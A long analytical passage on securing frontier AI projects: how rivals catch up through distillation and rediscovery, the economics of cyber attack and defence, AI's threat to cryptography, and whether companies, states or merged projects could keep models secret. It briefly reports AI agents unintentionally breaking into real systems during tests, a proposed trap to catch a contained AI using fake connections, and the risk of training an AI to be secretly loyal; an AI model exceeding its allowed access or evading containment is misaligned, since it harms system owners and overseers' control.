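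Suppose a rival is considering a research project that would cost $100 million and be worth $500 million if it succeeded (the numbers are invented). If the rival thinks it has a 10% chance of success, the expected payoff is $50 million, which is less than the cost, so it won't start. Then the leader demonstrates a working version. The rival still doesn't know how to build one, but it now puts its chance at 60%. The expected payoff rises to $300 million, so the project is clearly worth starting.

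A project could keep a breakthrough quiet by not releasing anything that depends on it, but others may still find it independently. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. By 1977, researchers in the United States had independently found and published the same main ideas. GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997, but its lead lasted only a few years.

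AI researchers can rediscover each other's results because they read the same papers and use similar chips, and many trained at the same universities. One of Moonshot's founders, for example, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Good operational security doesn't slow rediscovery. Epoch AI doubts that companies with less computing power will make discoveries faster than the leaders, since they can run fewer experiments, but a rival only has to make the same discoveries a little later.

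### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months, so open-weight models don't seem to have been catching up. The lag was about seven months on a single test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

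The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that also used private tests, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, its four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The post also notes that some of the outside services that run open models for testers may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

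Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, so estimates for China differ a little from those for open models. Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI headline that gmays posted on Hacker News, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* puts Moonshot's model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks also measure other abilities, so Amodei may still have been right about hacking.

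These estimates all compare models that outsiders can test, so they understate the lead of a company with a stronger private model. Even so, they are much closer to the few months that Bostrom expected in 2017 if developers shared a lot than to the couple of years he expected if they shared little. The leading companies now keep their weights and most of their methods secret, and this hasn't given them a lead of years.

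### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are the best-known case of a rival matching an advance whose developer kept the details secret. OpenAI previewed the first one, o1, in September 2024. It hid the full reasoning and didn't publish the training method, but it did say that it had used reinforcement learning. It also published graphs in which the results improved with more of this training and with more time to think, so every rival could see which direction was worth pursuing.

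DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. R1 did about as well as o1 on several tests, and DeepSeek published its weights and a paper on the training method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though it calls the figure for o1 a speculative guess.

People immediately disagreed about how DeepSeek had done it. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported the White House AI czar's claim that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI. NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), also thought distillation was likely. It suggested distilling different models into newly trained ones to see whether they ended up with similar abilities.

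DeepSeek gives its own researchers more credit. Its paper describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without worked examples to imitate. This suggests that DeepSeek could do the essential step itself once it knew the step was worthwhile. But R1-Zero started from a model that may already have learned from other companies' outputs, so the experiment isn't conclusive.

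R1 was also less useful than its test scores suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

### Copying, skill and chips

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model. Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, notes that he gave no specific evidence. It quotes the researcher Braden Hancock, who said that Fable had been public only since 1 July and that two weeks was too short to generate the data, train a model and release it. Hancock may have slightly underestimated the time available. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shut off access to Fable in June because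 of export controls, so some customers must have had it before then. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models, or used Fable only for the last part of training.

Most of the specialists quoted in the press think that distillation helped but that it can't explain the whole result. Mowshowitz agrees and attributes many of Kimi K3's gains to its size. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it is the largest open model so far. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who credits strong research by a small, very talented team. He adds that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

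Chips remain the followers' main handicap. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold gap. If distillation cut the necessary computing power to a third, for example, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips would still have less than a third of what it needed. It would have to make up the rest with better methods or more chips, or accept a weaker model. Distillation alone can't teach a model everything about reasoning, so the follower still has to run its own reinforcement learning.

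Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do relatively well at programming, but this doesn't help much to settle the question, because their developers could have copied that skill from American models or chosen to work on it because it is useful.

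Anthropic can't say how much its rivals gained, though an executive quoted in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* called the gains "substantial". But *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories wouldn't suffer massively if they lost access. The Chinese companies know best how much they gained, but they have good reasons not to disclose it.

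AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. Staying ahead may matter for market share, but it is little comfort to a careful project, because a rival that skips the safety work and reaches a dangerous level of capability four months after the leader is still a threat.

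### Selling the model or keeping the lead

A project that sells access to its best model lets any paying customer copy some of its capability by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. CNAS argues that a developer loses more by helping a competitor than it earns from distillers' purchases. That is surely right, but the developer can't reliably tell distillers from other customers. To shut them out completely, it would have to give up the revenue from everyone else.

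A leading project could sell older models and keep its newest for its own research. Suppose a rival needs four months after a public release to match a model. If the leader first uses the model privately for six months, its lead grows from four months to ten, unless the rival can match it another way. The delay wouldn't slow a rival that was already three months from finding the same method. Withholding new models also doesn't undo what rivals learned from those already sold. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a follower may not need access to Claude or GPT.

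Holding a model back costs a project money it needs for computing power to stay ahead. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month. Delaying only the newest model would cost less than that a month, because customers would keep buying the older ones, at least until a competitor offered something better. If the lost revenue meant buying fewer chips, the delay could shorten the lead it was supposed to protect. In 2013 Muehlhauser suggested that a single donor could quietly fund a friendly AI team, but very few donors could replace even one month of Anthropic's sales.

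## The economics of attack and defence

Security takes money and time that a careful project could have spent on research. How much it takes depends on whether attacking a computer system is easier than defending one. Wei Dai, who had tried to help the defenders, thought attack was far easier. He had written Crypto++, a popular encryption library, partly to prepare for something like the hostile superintelligence in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

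By 2012 Wei Dai had changed his mind. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, he wrote that the economics of security seemed "very unfavorable to the defense, in every field except cryptography". A 2004 report had promised virus-safe computing for Windows XP, but eight years later malware still got past the newest operating systems. Even the security programs OpenSSH and OpenSSL had contained flaws that let attackers in. He concluded that a friendly AI team would need more resources than its attackers, which was one of his reasons for opposing any attempt to build a friendly AI in a basement.

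### Why one flaw can be enough

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson gives a simple numerical argument for the attacker's advantage. He imagines that Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. Brian works for the army and has to find the computer's flaws before Paddy does.

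The software has 1,000,000 bugs. A tester would need an average of one billion hours to find any particular bug, but finds some bug every thousand hours. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

After a year Paddy has found one bug, and Brian, who has done 10,000 times as much work, has found about 10,000. But those are only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that Brian has missed Paddy's bug and Paddy can still use it to attack. (The paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, but finding that many would take Brian 100 million hours.)

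After *H* hours of testing, a tester has found a share 1 − e^(−*H*/*M*) of the bugs, where *M* is the average time needed to find a particular one. Brian needs 2.3 billion hours, 2.3 million times as many as Paddy, for a 90% chance of having already found Paddy's bug. With *N* bugs, the defender has to do about 2.3 × *N* times as much testing as the attacker. This supports Wei Dai's claim for large programs, but in a program with ten bugs the defender would need only 23 times the attacker's effort.

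Anderson considered three ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but Paddy then needs about a hundred volunteers, or other attackers to trade with, which is still far less than Brian needs. Second, one change may remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a common type of memory error. Third, the designers can make the part that enforces security small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it makes life harder for the outside developers whose programs attract customers. A company in a race also has good commercial reasons to ship a product first and fix it later.

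Spending more doesn't always improve security. When customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The European banks became careless and suffered far more fraud than the American banks, despite spending more on security. An AI company with a dangerous model is in a similar position to the European banks, because most of the harm from losing it would fall on other people. A project that takes the danger of unfriendly AI seriously has a better reason to spend its security budget well.

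### Security as strong as cryptography

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early ideas about digital money, thought Wei Dai had given up on security too soon. In a passage quoted in Dai's post, he argued that if security against malware could be as strong as the best encryption, it wouldn't matter how smart a hostile program was or what goals it had. He thought researchers should work on security questions because he considered "AGI" and "friendliness" hopelessly vague.

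Encryption is a good model because it reverses the economics of Anderson's example. Adding one bit to a key takes the defender almost no extra work and doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10 billion billion years to go through every 128-bit key. But a longer key only helps if the attacker has to guess it. Most intruders look for a bug in the surrounding software or trick someone who has the key.

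Programmers can strengthen software by proving mathematically that it does what its specification requires. In 2009 a team completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. At the same rate, a proof for the 35 million lines that Anderson attributed to Windows 2000 would take about 80,000 person-years. Developers also have to verify from the bottom up, so they have to replace a lot of working software before anything else can run. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce the labour, but somebody still has to specify correctly what "secure" means.

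As of 2026, verification can protect a few small, critical components, such as the program that controls access to a model's weights, but not everything a research laboratory uses. A proof about software also assumes that the processor works as documented. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of processor flaws that let programs read data they should not have been able to access.

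People are a harder problem. Wei Dai imagined living in an impregnable fortress while an unfriendly AI persuaded him, with a convincing but false argument, to adopt its goals. He would lose everything the fortress was supposed to protect, even though nobody had broken in. He concluded that you can't define subversion of a person or an AI without referring to goals, so solving security completely would be about as hard as solving friendliness. An ordinary project faces a smaller version of this problem when a spy recruits an employee who is authorized to open its files.

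Szabo's answer to this was law, which he called the other important thing to study. Commenters replied that financial firms often outmanoeuvre their regulators, and that restraining the weak is easier than restraining the strong. Law deters some insiders, but the short sentence given to the former Google engineer Linwei Ding suggests that it deters them only modestly, and it has little power over a foreign intelligence service. When Wei Dai asked how likely anyone was to achieve security as strong as encryption, Szabo declined to give a probability, saying it would be false precision.

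### The defender's own ground

Anderson's example assumes that the attacker wins by finding one bug. Gaynor's 2018 essay, *The worst truism in information security*, disputes the idea that a defender's job is to leave no flaws, and lists measures that help even when flaws remain. A sandbox confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over needs another flaw to get further. Other measures make flaws harder to exploit or reduce the value of what an attacker can reach. Monitoring can reveal an intruder early enough to limit the damage.

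Monitoring can reverse Anderson's asymmetry, because an intruder who needs several steps must avoid notice at every one. If each step carries an independent 20% chance of detection (an invented figure), an intruder who needs ten steps has only an 11% chance of completing them unnoticed.

Defenders also know their own network and can set traps in it. For example, they might leave a worthless file that looks like model weights and sets off an alarm when opened. A commenter on Wei Dai's post proposed a similar trap for containing an AI, in which fake network connections would alert its keepers if it tried to use them.

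In practice, detection has been uneven. OpenAI's security staff found the recorder in its conference room after about two days, but Ding copied files from Google for almost a year. Anthropic learned only by reviewing old records that its models had reached real computer systems. A defender who controls the systems still has to monitor them, and an attacker who switches off the monitoring regains the old advantage.

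### What AI changes

AI makes the attacker's skilled labour much cheaper. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the models' hacking ability was improving faster than earlier trends had suggested.

AI agents have already broken into real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated the break-in, found that hundreds of agents had taken part. OpenAI did not intend this attack, and Anthropic did not intend the intrusions by its models, but these cases show what a determined attacker could do with similar models. On 20 October the NSA and other agencies published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

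CyberScoop reports that the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expected advanced AI hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, despite AI companies' restrictions. They said in a statement that AI would transform both attack and defence.

The defenders' best hope is that AI finds flaws faster than attackers can use them. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, thinks AI will eventually find every flaw now hidden in software. *'This isn't over'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as expecting "two years of pretty scary disclosures" first. Prince sells security services, so he has reasons to sound both alarming and hopeful, but Anderson's numbers show how he could be right.

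Suppose AI multiplies both Paddy's and Brian's testing hours by a thousand. Brian still has 10,000 times as many as Paddy, and he fixes every bug as soon as he finds it.

| Time since both got the AI | Bugs Paddy has found | Share of all bugs Brian has found | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 83 | 57% | 36 |
| Three months | 250 | 92% | 21 |
| Six months | 500 | 99.3% | 3 |
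| One year | 1,000 | 99.995% | Almost certainly none |

For the first few months Paddy is far more dangerous, because he has dozens of usable flaws instead of one, but then he runs out. His old advantage came from the huge number of bugs that nobody had looked at. Brian's larger budget starts to matter once he can search nearly all of them. If Paddy alone gets the AI, he has about 1,000 flaws by the end of the year, and Brian has missed 99% of them.

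Real defenders won't do as well as Brian in the table. New code brings new bugs, and some customers take months to install a patch. Flaws may also be quicker to find than to fix. Anderson joked that Microsoft would stop reading Brian's reports long before he finished, and with AI, Brian would send nearly a million reports in a year.

The leading AI project has an advantage that nobody mentioned in the 2012 exchange. If its newest model is the best in the world at hacking, the project can use that model to look for weaknesses in its own systems before anyone else has one as good. It has to act quickly, because rivals may catch up within months and a thief who steals the model gets the same ability at once. Outsiders can also use one company's model to attack another, as researchers at Hacktron AI did when they broke into OpenAI's systems with one of Anthropic's models.

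### The warning about encryption

By late 2026, AI had also begun to threaten cryptography, the one field where Wei Dai had thought defenders were winning. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found better attacks in July on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for stored data. Neither attack affected systems in use.

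On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. Both standards are post-quantum, meaning they are supposed to resist quantum computers, which could solve some mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, at the sizes people use, the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far out of reach. But the group expected somebody to improve the attack soon. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems and designing them so that engineers can quickly replace a scheme that fails.

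According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the NSA's warning two days later concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency told operators of national security systems to isolate and monitor anything they couldn't fix immediately. Officials said the threat wasn't immediate and widespread, but they haven't said which methods are affected, so outsiders can't judge how serious the discovery is.

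This doesn't refute Szabo, because his claim was conditional on certain mathematical problems being hard, and the published results don't break AES as people use it. The most exposed methods are those that let two strangers agree on a key over the internet or check each other's signatures. A project with its own isolated network can avoid some of these methods by having staff deliver secret keys in person, which a company with millions of customers can't do.

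Replacing these methods takes years, partly because many applications and devices contain their own encryption code. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until the end of 2031 to change how they sign data. The deadline for most other systems is 2035. Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum encryption but still rely on older methods to prove who is at the other end.

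The NSA has warned, according to IBTimes UK, that buyers may be unable to update the signature checks built into equipment they already own. A processor uses these checks at startup to decide which software to trust, and a project that sends its weights to a protected chip relies on similar signatures to confirm that the chip is genuine. An attacker who could forge those signatures might trick the project into sending its weights to a fake machine. A project that buys chips today for use in 2029 therefore has to guess which signatures will still be safe then.

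The discoveries are also worth stealing. Philip Reiner of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that AI companies need to protect their models "like the national security assets they've become". An AI company that finds a way to break a widely used code must also keep the method secret until everyone else has replaced the code.

### Paying for security in lost time

A project can buy guards and encrypted disks, but some protection also slows the research. On an isolated network, a researcher who needs new software has to wait for someone to screen it and bring it in. If the project restricts access to information, an engineer may spend a week on a fault that a colleague in another team could have explained in five minutes. Vetting delays hiring. A project that hires 200 people a year and keeps each waiting three months loses 50 person-years annually, unless the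 new hires can start on less sensitive work.

Security measures slow a careful project down, which uses up the lead they are supposed to protect. A measure is worth taking if it is expected to save more lead than it uses up. If it reduces the chance of a leak from *p* to *q*, and a leak would shorten the lead by *D* months, the expected saving is (*p* − *q*) × *D* months.

The numbers in this example are invented. A project has a 12-month lead and a 40% chance of a leak that would destroy nine-tenths of it, or 10.8 months. An isolated network would reduce the chance to 15% but shorten the lead by 1.5 months. The expected saving is 0.25 × 10.8, or 2.7 months, so the network is worth having. Adding strict compartments would reduce the chance from 15% to 10% and shorten the lead by another 1.5 months. The lead is now 10.5 months, of which a leak would destroy 9.45, so the expected saving is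 only about half a month and the compartments aren't worth adding.

| Protection | Lead if nothing leaks | Chance of a leak | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the new measures | 12 months | 40% | 7.7 months |
| Isolated network | 10.5 months | 15% | 9.1 months |
| Isolated network and strict compartments | 9 months | 10% | 8.2 months |

The average can be misleading, however, if the safety work takes a fixed amount of time. If the project needs eight months, strict compartments are best, because they give it a 90% chance of having enough time, compared with 85% for the network alone. If it needs 11 months, either measure guarantees failure, so the project does best to take neither and accept a 60% chance that nothing leaks. The right amount of security therefore depends on how long the safety work takes, which is the number people disagree about most.

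The real chances of a leak are almost as uncertain, and so is how much security slows research. Will DePue remarked that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", but he gave no figure for the slowdown. Measures that take hardly any research time, such as deleting forgotten copies of the weights or revoking access that nobody uses, are easier to decide on because a project doesn't need to know the probabilities precisely.

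How much of its lead a project loses to security also depends on what its rivals do. If they have to isolate their own networks too, everyone slows down and the leader loses little or none of its lead. A project can also put off the measures that slow its work most until shortly before that work becomes dangerous, provided it has already built the facilities and vetted the staff. If it waits too long, its secrets will have leaked before the restrictions begin.

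## Which kind of organisation could keep the secret

A charity, a company and a government can't all take the same precautions. Only a government can imprison people for leaking, for example, but a government that guards a project will also expect to decide what happens to its AI. The choice of organisation therefore affects who could steal the AI and who would control it.

| Form | What it could hide | Attackers it could keep out | Who would control the AI |
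|---|---|---|---|
| Small hidden team | Its existence, as long as it needs few chips | Anyone who doesn't know where to look | The founders and their donor |
| Private company | Its weights and some of its methods | Criminals and most rival firms | Executives, directors and investors |
| State project | Its weights and methods, but not its buildings | Most attackers, and perhaps the leading states | The head of government and the security services |
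| Merged or international project | Much the same as a state project, with more staff to watch | Much the same, though it would attract more attacks | One government, or several by vote |

### A team that nobody notices

Muehlhauser suggested in 2013 that one donor could discreetly fund a friendly AI team. The small size of such a team supports his suggestion, because fewer people could leak its methods. If each person who knows the methods has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak is about 1% for a team of ten and 63% for a company where 1,000 people know them.

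Wei Dai pointed out that most AGI researchers probably already knew of Yudkowsky, so a hidden team would need someone else to lead it. The team would also have few people to catch errors, and could build an unfriendly AI by accident even if it kept its secret.

The need for computing power has since made the idea implausible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips. They put the 2025 price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, so 10,000 would cost more than $300 million, not counting the building and electricity. A very rich donor could afford that but would struggle to hide it, because governments can trace chip sales and look for unusual power consumption.

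Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years about 41 chips could do a job that once took 10,000. A hidden team could then build a model as good as today's best, but so could many others, and the large companies would have better models by then.

### A private company

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI board members about Chinese spying, argued after he left the company that AI firms could guard their ideas much better than they do. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares them with quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade. Several people at such firms had told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms keep their secrets. He guesses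 that only dozens of people at an AI company need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor closely.

The comparison is a bit generous. Trading firms mostly hide their secrets from one another, and they lose some too. In 2024 Jane Street, the firm he names, sued a rival over a strategy it accused two departing traders of taking.

Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), gives two reasons why AI companies will spend too little on security. First, most of the harm from a breach falls on other people. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that pays for strong security falls behind competitors that don't. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a security measure that slows research by 10%. A company that adopted it alone might lose its place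 in the market, but if every American company adopted it, the country would keep 90% of its pace instead of giving all its progress away.

Scher and colleagues expect that if a company built superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with minimal public oversight. Nobody outside the company would have chosen those people, though they might be the ones a careful project would want in charge.

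### The case for a state project

Aschenbrenner illustrates the threat to AI companies with past attacks by governments and lesser attackers, who have taken over iPhones knowing only the phone number, altered Google's source code, and got into an atomic weapons programme with no outside connection. He expects AGI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency, which would commit billions of dollars, thousands of staff and even special forces. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal AGI weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought getting the chance below 10% would take "more or less, a government project".

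Only the state can vet people intensively and threaten leakers with prison, and it has the NSA's knowledge of how other states attack. Aschenbrenner's proposed security measures are much the same as those of SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. He stresses that data centres running finished models would need the same protection as those training them, since thieves could copy the weights from either.

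He wanted all this partly for safety. He argued that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, including perhaps six extra months of alignment research at the critical moment, while a lead of one to two months would leave no such margin.

The central estimate comes from one anonymous expert, and Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record isn't perfect. His list of successful attacks includes the theft from the US government of 22 million security clearance files, which describe the kind of people a state project would rely on.

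He also predicted in 2024 that, without better security, American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He expected the American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Two years later, the best Chinese models were only months behind. That is consistent with his warning, but Chinese companies could also have caught up through distillation, published papers and good research of their own.

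Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 study of model weights, has a more limited proposal, in which the White House would coordinate a national sprint to develop SL5 protection. The aim is "optionality", or having the tools ready without having to use them at once, so that preparing doesn't slow research. Government agencies would improve methods for checking software and share tamper-proofing technology that the United States has kept to itself. Teams from the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter with methods that commercial testers can't use.

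The most expensive part is a set of secure data centres. The government would start with small pilot sites that could run models but not do the main training. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them through partnerships with companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

Nevo suggests that a pilot site could also serve as an emergency shelter for a model found after training to need protection. This is a useful fallback, but it would not help if a thief had already copied the weights during training.

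### What the Manhattan Project kept secret

Aschenbrenner's best example of successful secrecy predates the Manhattan Project. In autumn 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably slow neutrons well enough to sustain a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard begged him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. With no published result to correct the mistake, the Germans turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed their bomb programme, though it was also far smaller than the American one.

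The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him. According to the US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995), Soviet intelligence had known about the British and American plans since September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its bomb project.

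Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Britain, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. In 1944 he moved with the British team to Los Alamos, where he worked in the Theoretical Division and passed on detailed bomb designs. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, offered to spy for the Soviets that November. He described implosion, which sets off a bomb by squeezing its plutonium core with explosives. Neither man knew that the other was spying. Hall gave less detail than Fuchs, but the Soviets could check the two men's reports against each other.

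Security staff on the wartime atomic bomb project investigated more than 1,500 "leaks", according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (FAS, 2014). *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the project's internal history from 1944, which claimed that prompt action had stopped spies from passing on "any substantial amount" of information. But Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950. The FBI learned about Hall soon afterward, but the government never charged him because a trial would have revealed that it was reading Soviet cables.

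In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb virtually identical to the first American one. OSTI says espionage probably brought the test forward by at least 12 to 18 months. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, and the Nuclear Museum reports that some experts say one to two years. Flerov, who helped build the Soviet bomb, told an interviewer that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017).

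A speaker in the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies* puts the effect much higher, saying that the Soviets needed only a fraction of the time and money because they could avoid every dead end. Soviet scientists admitted that the reports had kept them from unproductive lines of work, but said they still had many questions to solve. A CIA history records that in October 1946 American analysts guessed, on very little evidence, that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The first Soviet bomb came only months before 1950.

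The Americans had the bomb to themselves for just over four years. If the spies saved the Soviets between six months and two years, they shortened that monopoly by between about a tenth and a third. Yudkowsky guessed that a leak would do much more damage with AGI, and that a rival who had the key ideas would need only 10% as much labour. The Soviets had the design but still had to build reactors and make plutonium, just as a rival with stolen methods still needs chips and a training run. Stealing the weights would be more like stealing a finished bomb, because the rival could skip the training run.

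The Manhattan Project kept its secret from most of Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. At first officials took money from other budgets, and in 1944 they secretly asked a few members of Congress for $800 million. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, explains that congressional leaders hid the sum under the phrase "expediting production" and that only seven or eight members knew. Patterson (1945), then under secretary of war, wrote that he and General Marshall had testified about the project in closed sessions and off the record.

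Officials repeatedly refused to let Albert Engel, a congressman who investigated military waste, visit the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. The war secretary asked Senator Harry Truman to stop inquiring and trust him. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, more than three years after Soviet intelligence first heard about the atomic bomb.

No German or Japanese spy ever got into the Manhattan Project, but Soviet spies did. OSTI attributes their success largely to sympathisers, most of whom volunteered out of conviction and not for money, and considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept them all out. AI projects also have to worry about insiders who act out of conviction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that some people inside AI companies may believe that everyone should have the weights, or that AIs themselves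 should be free.

### Who would be in command

Yudkowsky doubted that those who could supply military-grade security would be fit to command the project. A government doesn't choose its ministers and generals for their understanding of alignment, and it probably wouldn't hand control of a superintelligence to the researchers it was protecting.

He wanted the technical leaders to be able to stop the AI's release by erasing the disks, but a government would probably call that sabotage.

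A government also controls who may enter. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The charges against him included his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. A safety researcher who advised against running a dangerous model could lose access in much the same way.

Nevo's plan might avoid some of this, because a company could keep directing its research in a building that the government owned. This would work as long as the two agreed. If they disagreed about whether to release or use the AI, the government would control who could enter the building.

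The government could instead set strict security rules for private companies and help them comply. The companies would keep control of their projects, and no single official could take over all of them by replacing one director. But the government would have to protect several projects at once.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether the United States and its allies should merge their projects. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them. But it would be a more attractive target, and spies might attack harder and earlier, before its protection was ready. A very large project might be easier to get into, since it would have so many people and buildings.

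Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies have similar models and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights. The chance that a thief gets at least one model is then 49%. A merged project would be safer as long as its own risk, even under heavier attack, stayed below 49%. But merging could expose research ideas to more people. If each company had 1,000 researchers, the merged project would have 3,000, and without strict compartments any of them could leak the best methods of all three companies.

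Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that more people would want to steal them, and it doesn't know which effect is larger. It thinks merging projects would do more to keep weights from weaker attackers than from China, which would try especially hard to steal them. It also thinks the government could secure several projects, though its researchers say they aren't experts on this.

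Forethought's main objection to a merger is the power it would give to a few people. Rival companies have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Without them, somebody could more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to one person, perhaps as preparation for a coup. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but China might respond by merging its own companies. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a merger would be harmful overall.

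That judgement depends partly on how dangerous unfriendly AI is. The researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and say that a higher figure might change their conclusion. Someone who expects the first careless AGI to kill everyone would see each extra project as another chance of disaster, and may consider a concentration of power the smaller risk.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* aims to gain the benefits of a single project without giving one country complete control. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Nine countries would found the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes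 and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), giving the other countries a say in only a few decisions makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

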